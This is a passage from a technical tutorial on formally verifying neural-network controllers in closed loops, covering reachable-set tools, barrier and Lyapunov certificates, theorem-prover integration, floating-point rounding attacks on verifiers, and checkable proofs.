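Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. They also proved that it reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds from any position on the runway, if its heading is off by less than 10 degrees. Both proofs assume Euler steps and cover only images that the generator can produce, so they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. The generator also produced flawed images when its latent variables were near their limits, so they narrowed the range of these variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8]. This made little difference to the measured distances, but it reduced the set of images that the proofs cover.

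The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting a given range represents. The range may also produce images that no camera would, which loosens the bounds. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes these variables, so its model produces exactly one image for each state. Its bounds on how well the system meets its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN across four control problems, and about 3.8 times narrower for a car braking in a driving simulator. The braking car's simulated path differed from its path with the simulator's own images by 4.45% of the range of the state variables, compared with 5.26% for the GAN.

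This model leaves out all variation between images of the same state, so a proof about it does not cover the same road in rain unless rain is part of the state. Geng and colleagues also trained the model to make the controller act as it does on real images. This improved the match, but when they gave this goal too much weight, the model fitted the controller instead of the camera. A user who later retrains the controller should therefore check the camera model again.

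Akinwande and colleagues kept the latent variables but gave each one a physical meaning, such as the lighting, and a range, so the verifier covers all lighting conditions in that range. To make the network easier to verify, they avoided layers that divide by a quantity computed from the input, because verifiers bound such divisions loosely. They also had the lighting enter through a product that the McCormick inequalities can enclose. On an emergency braking problem with colour images, for which nobody had published verification results, they resolved over 80% of the starting states. This means that the procedure either proved a cell safe or found a real violation of the model in it, so the share proved safe is smaller.

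In their model the lighting can change arbitrarily at every step, although they held it fixed during each training run. Treating the disturbance as changing rather than constant is the safe choice, because the proof then also covers a car that drives in and out of shadows. As with the other generators, the guarantee covers the model's images and applies to the real car only as far as they match the images from its camera.

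## Extend the proof from one step to many

The proofs about the braking car so far cover only half a second. To cover a longer journey, a user can put a fixed number of steps into one query, or compute the set of possible states after each step. Both methods cover only a limited time. A proof for a journey of any length needs a function of the state whose behaviour over one step rules out unsafe states at every later step.

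### Several steps in one query

To unroll a loop, the user copies the network and the equations of motion once for each step and feeds each copy's result into the next. The section on queries did this for two half-seconds. Suppose that the braking in the second half-second must not exceed 1, so that passengers are not jolted twice. A violation is then a starting state with 3v′ − d′ > 1. Substituting the equations of motion gives

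3v′ − d′ = 3.5v − d − 1.5u − 0.15v²

This has a maximum of 4/15, or about 0.27, at d = 8 and v = 8/3, where the network is just about to brake in the first half-second. The query is therefore unsatisfiable and the requirement holds.

Unrolling is precise because the solver checks whole runs, but the query grows with every step. The cruise-control network in the closed-loop competition has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every tenth of a second for five seconds. An unrolled query contains 50 copies of the network, or 5,000 neurons, and 50 copies of the physics. If the requirement must hold throughout, the query also needs an "or" with 50 alternatives, one for a violation at each step.

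The environment model must run in discrete steps and use only operations the solver supports. If the model contains enclosures, someone must also estimate the possible speeds at each step before writing the query.

### One reachable set after another

The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time. A set-based tool computes an outer approximation of this set after the first step, starts the second step from that approximation, and repeats the process for each later step. Each calculation covers only one copy of the network, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The tool can also work directly with differential equations by using Taylor models, as the previous section described. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the time limit.

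Errors build up because each step starts from every state in the previous set, including the impossible ones. After half a second, the smallest box around the braking cars has distances from 6 to 9 and speeds from 1.2 to 2.78. But the box also contains the state d = 6 and v = 2.78, which no car reaches. In that state 3v − d is 2.33, while the true maximum is 0.27. The car that is 6 metres away started at d = 8 and v = 4, braked hardest, and now travels at 1.2. The fastest car is still more than 8 metres away. The box does not record this link between distance and speed, so a verifier using it cannot prove that the second braking stays below 1.

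The next step also includes the impossible car, so the error grows. After a full second, the box method puts the nearest car 4.61 metres from the obstacle, while the nearest possible car is 5.4 metres away. The error grows most when the motion rotates the set. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box of twice its area, so boxing the set after each of ten such turns multiplies the area by about 1,000. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

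A shape that records dependence between variables helps. The zonotope from the section on abstract domains gives

3v′ − d′ = −1.425 + 0.35e₁ − 0.25e₂ − 1.5e₃ − 0.075e₄

which is at most 0.75, enough to prove the requirement. The user can also split the starting set, or unroll a few steps at a time and compute a new box only after each group.

An outer approximation that includes an unsafe state proves neither safety nor a violation, because the system may never reach that state. To prove a violation, tools use simulation to look for a single run that reaches an unsafe state. CORA and JuliaReach then enclose that run in a narrow reachable set, because simulation alone has numerical errors.

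### The 2026 closed-loop competition

The four tools in the 2026 competition all compute reachable sets, and none is based on an SMT solver. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach are the Taylor-model tools from the previous section. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the physics, while immrax uses intervals and polytopes, with linear bounds on the network. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) records that a fifth tool, the star-set tool NNV, took part the year before.

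Some of the 12 benchmarks had several controllers or requirements. The table gives the time in seconds for each proof. A dash means the report lists no result or size, and "unknown" means the tool could not decide.

| Benchmark | State variables | Controller's layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
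| TORA, stay in a region | 4 | 3 hidden | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 66 |
| TORA, reach a goal (sigmoid) | 4 | 3 × 20 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | – | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 | 135 | – | unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
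| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | unknown | – | – | unknown |

The previous section covered two of the remaining benchmarks, VerticalCAS and the single pendulum. The other two are an airplane with 12 state variables and CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found violations by the airplane and by a second double-pendulum controller. The immrax times are for continuous feedback.

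The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers each. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyze much larger networks in isolation. The number of state variables does not predict difficulty well. CORA solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, in half a minute, but nobody solved the docking problem, which has four.

Splitting the starting set accounts for many of the long run times. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's requirement only for starting positions and velocities within 0.004 of zero instead of 0.4. Because six variables are uncertain, this smaller starting set has a trillionth of the original volume.

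Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on docking to its requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft and contains square roots. Another likely reason is that the requirement leaves almost no margin. At the nearest starting point the limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the fastest spacecraft there travels at 0.396. A 2% error in the reachable set is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting velocities, which widens the margin considerably.

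CartPole is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 steps. CORA proved the requirement after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% of the starting set's volume. CROWN-Reach could not decide a benchmark listed in its results as "Balancing", which is presumably the same one.

How a controller is trained can matter more for verification than the choice of tool. For the navigation task, one network was trained on individual states and another on sets of states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds, with repeated splitting, and the second in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

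The benchmarks and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025. The main improvement was in speed. After its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, JuliaReach needed 14 minutes for the double pendulum instead of 40.

### Splitting in the middle of a run

*Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues (September 2026), presents CLIPPER, which combines unrolling with the methods of network verifiers. CLIPPER unrolls the whole run into one computation graph and represents the physics as polyhedral enclosures. It first computes a box for each step, which supplies the ranges for the enclosures. If the boxes are too loose to prove the requirement, it propagates linear bounds backwards through the graph to bound a later state directly in terms of the starting state. This preserves relationships between quantities, such as a car's distance and its braking.

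If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem. Like an ordinary verifier, it can split the starting set or a neuron, but it can also split the state at an intermediate step, for example into cars slower and faster than 2 metres per second after one second. Each half then needs new ranges for all later steps. CLIPPER chooses a split by using gradients to estimate how much each option would improve the bound. On two benchmarks, with up to 96 pieces, splitting intermediate states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15% to 25% longer.

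They tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time by Euler steps. These are the times in seconds for the eight whose requirements hold:

| Benchmark | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 |
| TORA, stay in a region | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Unicycle | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | failed |
| Attitude control | 30 | 3.5 | failed | 20.0 |
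| Navigation 1 | 30 | 865 | 265 | failed |
| Navigation 2 | 30 | 106 | 7.4 | failed |
| Quadrotor | 50 | failed | failed | failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | failed | failed | failed |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight, more than any other tool. It was slower than CORA on the unicycle and navigation tasks, where changes in heading rotate the reachable set. CLIPPER outputs its sets as boxes, which fit rotated sets loosely (the wrapping effect), so it has to split more often.

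Its lead may partly reflect how the other tools were set up. In the 2026 competition, CORA proved the attitude-control and quadrotor requirements that it failed to prove here. The researchers had to modify CROWN-Reach for discrete time, and their version failed on cruise control, a benchmark that CROWN-Reach's own developers verified in three seconds.

Sampled runs indicate that the other four requirements are false in discrete time. The airplane's requirement is also false in continuous time, but the competition tools proved the other three in continuous time, one for the single pendulum and two for TORA. Euler's method is a likely cause of the difference. TORA's cart swings on a spring, and Euler's method with half-second steps enlarges that kind of swing by about 12% per step, roughly tripling it in five seconds. A user who verified only the discrete model would reject a good controller.

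### Meeting in the middle

Reachable sets tend to be largest and least precise at the end of a run. FABRIC, from March 2026, replaces the last few forward steps with an analysis that works backwards from the unsafe states. For a 50-step run, the tool could compute forward sets for the first 47 steps and, separately, a backward set of all states that could reach an unsafe state within three steps. The whole run is safe if none of the forward sets contains an unsafe state and the last one doesn't overlap the backward set.

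To prove safety, the tool over-approximates the backward set so that it includes every state that might reach an unsafe state. For a requirement to reach a goal, the tool under-approximates the backward set so that it includes only states that are certain to reach the goal. The last forward set must then lie entirely inside this backward set.

Akinwande and colleagues compute the larger kind of set by encoding one step as a mixed-integer program and finding the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which the next state can be unsafe. These bounds form a box. The enclosures are tighter on a smaller range, so they rebuild the enclosures on this box and repeat. On the attitude-control benchmark, the final sets were more than 2,900 times smaller than those of an earlier method. For the smaller kind, the tool picks a candidate box and uses forward analysis to confirm that every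 state in it reaches the goal.

The table compares the running times, in seconds, of FABRIC and forward analysis alone on the largest controller for each benchmark. One forward run checks both requirements, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | Forward only, both requirements | FABRIC, reach the goal | FABRIC, avoid danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
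| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

FABRIC cut the total time for the unicycle by almost three quarters but doubled it for attitude control. For TORA, which forward analysis solves in seconds, the backward steps are unnecessary. Working backwards helps on some hard problems, but the results are not yet enough to predict which ones.

### A proof for any number of steps

Suppose the braking car must never hit the obstacle, so d must never fall below zero. The proof cannot rely on d ≥ 0 alone, because one step can lead from d ≥ 0 to d < 0. For example, a car at d = 1 and v = 4 is past the obstacle half a second later. The proof must therefore include the reason the braking car never reaches such a state.

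A stronger condition does so: d ≥ 2v, with v between 0 and 4. Every starting state meets it, and the car at d = 8 and v = 4 only just does. Now suppose a car meets the condition at some step. After the next step, the equations of motion give

d′ − 2v′ = d − 2.5v + u + 0.1v²

If the brake is on, u = 3v − d and the right side is 0.5v + 0.1v². If the brake is off, d is at least 3v and the right side is at least as large. The right side is therefore nonnegative in both cases, so d′ ≥ 2v′. The speed cannot rise, since braking and drag only reduce it. It also cannot become negative, because d ≥ 2v limits the braking to v, so the speed after half a second of braking and drag is at least 0.5v − 0.05v².

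The condition therefore holds after one step, and by the same argument after every later step. In the half-second model, the car never hits the obstacle and never drives backwards. The car that drove backwards in the previous section started at d = 2 and v = 3, which violates the condition.

The function d − 2v is a barrier certificate. To check it, a verifier needs only one copy of the network and the physics, however long the journey is. The distance never increases, so a box with d from 0 to 10 and v from 0 to 4 covers all relevant states. For every state in the box, the verifier has to prove

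d < 2v, or (d′ ≥ 2v′ and 0 ≤ v′ ≤ 4)

With this method, no error accumulates over time, but the environment model and its enclosures must be valid over the whole region, not just near the states of a typical run. Someone must also find the function, and a failed check does not show whether the system is unsafe or the function is badly chosen.

### Lyapunov conditions

A barrier certificate shows that the system stays out of danger. To show that it settles at a desired state x*, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at x* and positive everywhere else. Write g(x) for the state one step after x. If there is a number κ between 0 and 1 such that

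V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

at every step, then after t steps V has fallen to at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. It tends to zero, and for a suitable V the state tends to x*. The braking car has no such function because a car at rest stays at rest at any distance, so there is no single state to which all cars return.

In another example, a cruise controller's speed error e becomes 0.5e + 0.1e² after one step, and V is e². An error of 2 shrinks to 1.4, but an error of 6 grows to 6.6. With κ = 0.19, the condition requires the error to shrink by at least 10% per step. This holds for every error between −4 and 4, but not for every error in the box from −6 to 6.

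The "or" from the section on abstract domains, which limits a condition to part of a box, solves this problem. In the version that Li and colleagues give, the user picks a level ρ and asks the verifier to prove, for every x in the box B,

V(x) ≥ ρ, or (V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B)

For the cruise controller, ρ = 16 works. Any state x in the box B with V(x) below ρ must satisfy the second alternative. Its successor g(x) is then in the box and has a smaller V, so the argument applies again at the next step. The requirement that g(x) stays in B is easy to overlook, but it is necessary because the region where V is below ρ may extend outside the box, where the verifier has checked nothing, and a state could jump there in one step.

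At x*, both sides of the Lyapunov condition are zero, so there is no margin, and a verifier that computes bounds cannot quite prove the condition there. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, 0.000001 in their example with κ = 0.1. The proof then shows only that V falls to about the tolerance divided by κ, here 0.00001. This means the system settles very close to the desired state, but the proof does not show that the system reaches it.

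In continuous time, the rate of change of V replaces the difference in V between two steps. This rate is ∇V(x) · f(x), the dot product of V's gradient and the state's velocity, and it must be at most −κV(x). The verifier checks this condition where V is between c₁ and c₂, which leaves out a small region around x*. It must also prove that the motion does not point out of the box anywhere on the edge where V is at most c₂. If both conditions hold, every run that starts in the box with V at most c₂ enters the small region in finite time.

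In continuous time, a barrier function h is at least zero in the safe region, where its rate of change must be at least −αh for some positive α. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it can fall, so it never becomes negative. As a query over a box, the condition is "h(x) < 0, or the rate of change is at least −αh(x)".

The same argument works with disturbances. Suppose a gust can raise V by at most ν in one step, so that V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν. If ν ≤ κρ, then from any state with V ≤ ρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The system therefore stays in the region forever, even if the gust changes at every step.

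SMT solvers can check the same conditions, and dReal was long the usual choice for continuous time. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues found that, for continuous systems with neural controllers, researchers had verified certificates only for linear, single-layer controllers, using dReal. In 2025, four developers of alpha-beta-CROWN reported that their tool checked continuous-time Lyapunov conditions 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. An independent comparison would be useful because they were evaluating their own work.

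### Dividing the proof between a theorem prover and a verifier

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle used the formula for its one neuron. With a larger network, the user can ask which braking would keep d ≥ 2v and v ≥ 0, whoever chooses it. The equations of motion give the answer:

2.5v − d − 0.1v² ≤ u ≤ 2v − 0.1v²

Any controller that stays within these limits and never outputs a negative u is safe for a journey of any length. As in the two-part argument in the section on queries, a verifier then has to check only the network, here for all states with d ≥ 2v and v between 0 and 4.

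Teuber and colleagues turned this division of labour into a general method in 2024. The method starts from a control envelope, which describes all the actions considered safe in each state. For a car approaching another, the envelope always allows full braking, but allows other accelerations only under conditions on the gap and the relative speed. The user then proves that any controller within the envelope avoids a collision forever. The proof is written in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with differential equations, and can cover continuous time even if the equations have no convenient solution.

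A program called ModelPlex then derives from the envelope a formula for checking whether an action is allowed in a given state. Engineers also use such formulas as runtime monitors. Here, the neural network verifier uses the formula to search for a state covered by the safety proof in which the network chooses a forbidden action. Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such state exists, the envelope's safety guarantee also holds for the network.

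These queries usually contain products of variables and many layers of "and" and "or", which most network verifiers reject. A second method, Mosaic, converts them for verifiers that accept only linear conditions:

1. It encloses each polynomial condition between piecewise-linear bounds, using OVERT, and adds the bounds to the query.
2. It divides the input space into regions, so that each region needs only one query in the standard form. The verifier therefore does not analyze the same inputs repeatedly.
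3. The verifier nnenum searches each region. Where it finds a possible violation, it returns a whole set of inputs on which every ReLU stays on one side of its kink.
4. On such a set the network is a linear function. The SMT solver Z3 can substitute that function and check the original polynomials exactly, with only the network's inputs as variables.

The last step removes spurious counterexamples, so Mosaic is complete for polynomial conditions on ReLU networks. The second step keeps the number of queries manageable. For an aircraft collision avoidance system, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, whereas simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

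That system is a version of VerticalCAS with larger networks than the competition's, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them for an intruder in level flight, excluding the advice "clear of conflict". The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in about 20 minutes each. The "do not climb" proof succeeded only because Z3 could rule out spurious counterexamples. The other six failed. In one case, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

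For each failing network, the tool took four to five and a half hours to list all the regions where the network breaks the rules, up to 49,428 per network. Such a list could guide retraining or show where a backup controller should take over. The two successful proofs hold only for intruders in level flight. With climbing or descending intruders, a less thorough search found violations by these two networks too.

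### General theorem provers

In the 2024 work, the researchers connected the KeYmaera X proof to the verifier's result with an argument on paper. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) automates this link. The user writes the condition on the network once, in Vehicle, which sends it to a network verifier and also exports it to a theorem prover (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra). In the prover, the user shows that any function that meets this condition makes the whole system safe.

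Their first example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind can change by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. The network reads the new measurement s and the previous one r, both between −3.25 and 3.25, and changes the car's sideways velocity by c. The condition on the network is

|c + 2s − r| < 1.25

This condition is chosen so that nearly everything cancels in the equations of motion. The car's next position depends only on three kinds of error: the change in the wind, the two sensor errors, and the network's deviation from r − 2s. The new sensor error counts twice, so the position is less than

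1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3

from the centre of the road. The next measurement is then within 3.25, where the network's condition applies again, and the car never leaves the road. The wind itself may become arbitrarily strong, as long as it changes gradually. A reachable-set tool could not cover this case, because the wind has no limit over an unlimited time.

In the second example, a network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, and its environment runs in continuous time. After a dose, the drug's concentration in the blood rises to a peak and then decays, following a formula with two exponentials. In the model, the time between doses must be at least the time a dose takes to reach its peak. The drug from all earlier doses is therefore already declining when the patient receives a new one, so the total concentration can never exceed the concentration at that moment plus the new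 dose's peak.

The network therefore only has to ensure that the present concentration plus the new peak does not exceed the safe limit. The exponentials are evaluated only at the time of the peak, which is fixed for a given patient, so they are constants. Daggitt and colleagues bound them by decimals, such as 0.4149 and 0.4150, and prove the bounds in Rocq. With the values in their example, the peak is at most 0.0416 times the dose. The condition is linear, and Marabou proved it for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The Rocq proof of the rest of the argument is about 1,200 lines long.

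This conversion works better than enclosing the exponentials over all times because a mathematical argument first reduces the problem to a single moment. But finding that argument takes an expert, whereas a reachable-set tool runs largely automatically. The result is only as realistic as the model, which treats the body as one container. The model was also tested with a network trained to meet the specification.

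The theorem prover accepts the condition on the network as an assumption, without checking the network verifier's work, so a bug in Vehicle or Marabou could undermine the whole proof. Daggitt and colleagues suggest that verifiers could in future supply proofs of their results for the prover to check.

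## Check the verdict against rounding, bugs and spurious answers

A verdict can be wrong even when the environment model is right. The verifier may have a bug, the deployed network may round numbers differently from the proof, or a reported violation may exist only in the converted model.

### A sum that depends on its order

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, as the "real" type in VNN-LIB allows. Computers usually run networks in a format such as float32, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. This format can store every whole number up to 16,777,216, or 2²⁴, but skips the odd ones just above it. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and the result of a longer sum depends on its order:

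(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

A neuron adds up many products, and the software that runs it chooses the order. *TAO* (2025) lists several reasons why the order can vary in deployed systems, including how software merges operations and schedules them on the processor. Because rounding depends on the order, the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

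Rounding hardly matters for the braking neuron. Within the example's ranges, float32 changes the braking u by less than two millionths and the next speed v′ by less than one millionth, and the requirement v′ ≤ 3 holds with a margin of 0.22.

But someone could design a network in which rounding decides the output. Suppose three extra neurons always output 16,777,216, 1 and 16,777,216, and the next layer adds the first two and subtracts the third to get s. The braking is now

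u = ReLU(3v − d − 8(1 − s))

In exact arithmetic, s is 1, so the last term vanishes and the car brakes as before. On a machine that adds in the first order, s is 0, so the sum inside the ReLU is at most −4 and the car never brakes. Starting at 4 metres per second, it is still travelling at 3.2 after half a second. A verifier that uses real numbers would still produce a valid proof that v′ ≤ 3 for this network, because the bound holds in exact arithmetic.

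### Networks that detect where they run

Szász and colleagues used networks of this kind to attack verifiers. Their networks detect features of the environment they run in, such as the order or precision of the arithmetic, and behave differently when they find them. They tried the attacks on several well-known verifiers, and all were vulnerable.

The usual protection is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that its interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues show that this is not enough, because the deployed network does not compute the exact result. If the verifier calculates s in the second order, no rounding occurs and its interval contains only 1, but the deployed network gets 0.

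Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a detector, so the attack is mainly a concern for users who receive a network from a supplier they do not trust.

### Protecting a proof against rounding

Outward rounding covers the deployed network if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and precision. In the first order, for example, it gives an interval from 0 to 2 for s, which contains both answers. The user then has to fix that order on the deployed machine, but fast GPU libraries often set the order themselves. The 2026 description of the verifier PyRAT claims floating-point soundness only for calculations on a CPU.

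The floating-point theory of SMT solvers models each rounding exactly, but it is slow and assumes a fixed order of operations. According to *TAO*, some systems make results repeatable by using special libraries or recording rounding decisions, but these systems run more slowly and take considerable engineering work.

A safety margin works for any order of addition, because the error from adding n numbers in float32 is always at most about (n − 1)/2²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. This bound is about 0.0000013 for 3v − d and about 4 for the rigged sum, which is large enough to reveal the trick. The user bounds the error for the whole network, works out its effect on v′, and asks the verifier to prove a stricter limit, such as v′ ≤ 2.999. In a large network the bound can be much larger than the actual error, because each neuron adds thousands of terms and each layer passes its error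 on to the next. The margin may then be larger than the requirement leaves room for.

### Wrong answers in the competitions

The organisers of the annual neural network verification competition record how often each tool gives an incorrect result or fails to supply a valid counterexample. The table combines the regular-track counts from Kaulen and colleagues and from Ladner and colleagues. In 2025 the organisers counted twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth. A dash means the tool had no recorded errors or did not enter.

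| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | – | – | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | – | – | 1 |
| NNV | – | 19 | – |
| PyRAT | – | 2 | – |

These counts include errors other than unsound proofs. Agate's total, for instance, reflects the late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The tolerance raised the 2025 total from 62 to 495 because it made more counterexamples valid, and each of these could contradict another tool's "unsatisfiable" verdict. The organisers introduced the tolerance after finding that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware.

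A tolerance can also make two opposite answers look correct. The claim v′ ≤ 25/9 is true for all distances from 8 to 10, but a car at d = 10.000001 can violate it. If the rules allowed an input to fall outside its range by a millionth, they would accept both a proof of the claim and a counterexample to it.

In 2026 the organisers therefore required every counterexample's input to meet the specification's input constraints exactly. They ran each input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX networks. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise a rival tool that had answered "unsatisfiable". This makes the scoring repeatable, although Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that extremely close cases still depend on numerical details.

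A false "unsatisfiable" is normally discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample, so some may go unnoticed. Two benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, half with a solution and half without, so the correct answers are known in advance. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to contain counterexamples that the usual search methods miss. Its 206 instances with such counterexamples revealed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou.

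The competition's version of SoundnessBench contains only linear, convolutional and ReLU layers, so it does not test the rules for products and sines that many environment models rely on. Users can run their own test by simulating the model from random states and checking that every result lies inside the verifier's bounds. A result outside the bounds proves that something is wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that the bounds are correct. The competition tool ACT automates a similar check.

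### A proof that another program can check

A "satisfiable" answer comes with an input that anyone can test. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) points out that "unsatisfiable" usually comes with no evidence, even though verifiers can have more than 20,000 lines of code. Some verifiers now produce a proof, or certificate, that a much smaller program can check.

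Take the earlier query about the braking network alone, which looks for a state with d ≤ 10 and v ≥ 3.6 in which the braking is below 0.4. Its certificate has two cases:

- With the brake off, 3v ≤ d. Multiplying v ≥ 3.6 by 3 gives 3v ≥ 10.8, and combining these with d ≤ 10 gives 10.8 ≤ 10.
- With the brake on, 3v = u + d. Since u is below 0.4 and d is at most 10, the same multiplication gives 10.8 < 10.4.

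The checker confirms that the two cases cover every state. For each case, it then multiplies the inequalities by their multipliers, adds them, and confirms that the result is false. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases or the multipliers. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking such a contradiction in exact fractions takes time proportional to the size of the constraints and multipliers.

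The checker has to be trustworthy too. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a new one in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. It calculates exactly, and they proved that if it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. These are the average times in seconds:

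| Network | ReLUs | Proofs checked | Marabou finds the answer | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision prediction | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted every proof tested. But the networks were small, and the researchers tested only the 456 of 506 proofs that were under 5 megabytes. They also had to switch off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because the new checker could not yet certify them. They suspect that exact arithmetic and simple data structures account for most of the extra time.

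Proof size is a serious limit because a proof records every case. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced the time to check them. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller, simplified network and separately proving that this network covers all the original's behaviour. They had not yet measured the savings.

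Other researchers want checkers to work with more than one verifier. *PICID* (2025) produces proofs in Alethe, an existing format for SMT solvers, and outperformed a network verifier and an SMT solver that also use Alethe. Duong and colleagues designed a proof format that different network verifiers can share, based on a tree of active and inactive neurons. They proved their checking algorithm correct, and in their tests it was much faster than earlier work. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually, but had not done so by 2026.

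A certificate may not cover the approximation of smooth functions, which is the most delicate step for environment models. Desmartin and colleagues note that Marabou does not produce proofs for its approximations of these functions. If a user replaces the car's v² with a variable s and the condition s ≥ 6v − 9, the certificate covers the resulting linear query but does not prove that v² ≥ 6v − 9. The user has to prove this tangent bound separately, as in the section on abstract domains.

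### Checking the verifier's rules

Another approach is to prove parts of the verifier correct. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) does this for abstract transformers, the rules that carry a shape through each operation. It represents the neurons and their bounds as symbols, rather than testing a rule on particular networks, and uses a solver to check whether the rule can ever exclude a possible value.

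When a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative l to a positive h, the usual upper bound on its output is the line h(z − l)/(h − l). If a programmer accidentally wrote hz/(h − l), the bound for z between −4 and 4 would be 0.5z. At z = 4 this allows an output of at most 2, but the ReLU returns 4. A solver that treats l, h and z as variables can find this error, or prove that the correct line never falls below the ReLU's output between l and h. This proof holds for networks of any size and structure, but it covers only the mathematical rule, so rounding in the program that applies the rule can still cause errors.

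*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) verifies a different component, the part of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides the inputs into pieces. If this part left a gap between two pieces, the verifier could prove both pieces safe and miss a violation in the gap. The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. Proving a whole verifier correct this way would be much harder, and Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible for a mature tool such as Marabou.

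### Reading the three answers

"Proved" means that the converted model meets the requirement. The proof carries over to the original equations only if no conversion left out any of their behaviour. A bare Euler step or a fixed strategy for the pilot can leave some out. The user should also check which method gave the answer, because some tools, for example NNV and its successor n2v, can use a statistical method on large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

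A counterexample reported for the converted model may not be a violation in the original one. To check it, the user should run the deployed network on the reported input, feed its action into the original equations, and repeat this for every time step. The replay must use the same disturbances and sensor errors as the counterexample, because a real violation may disappear without them.

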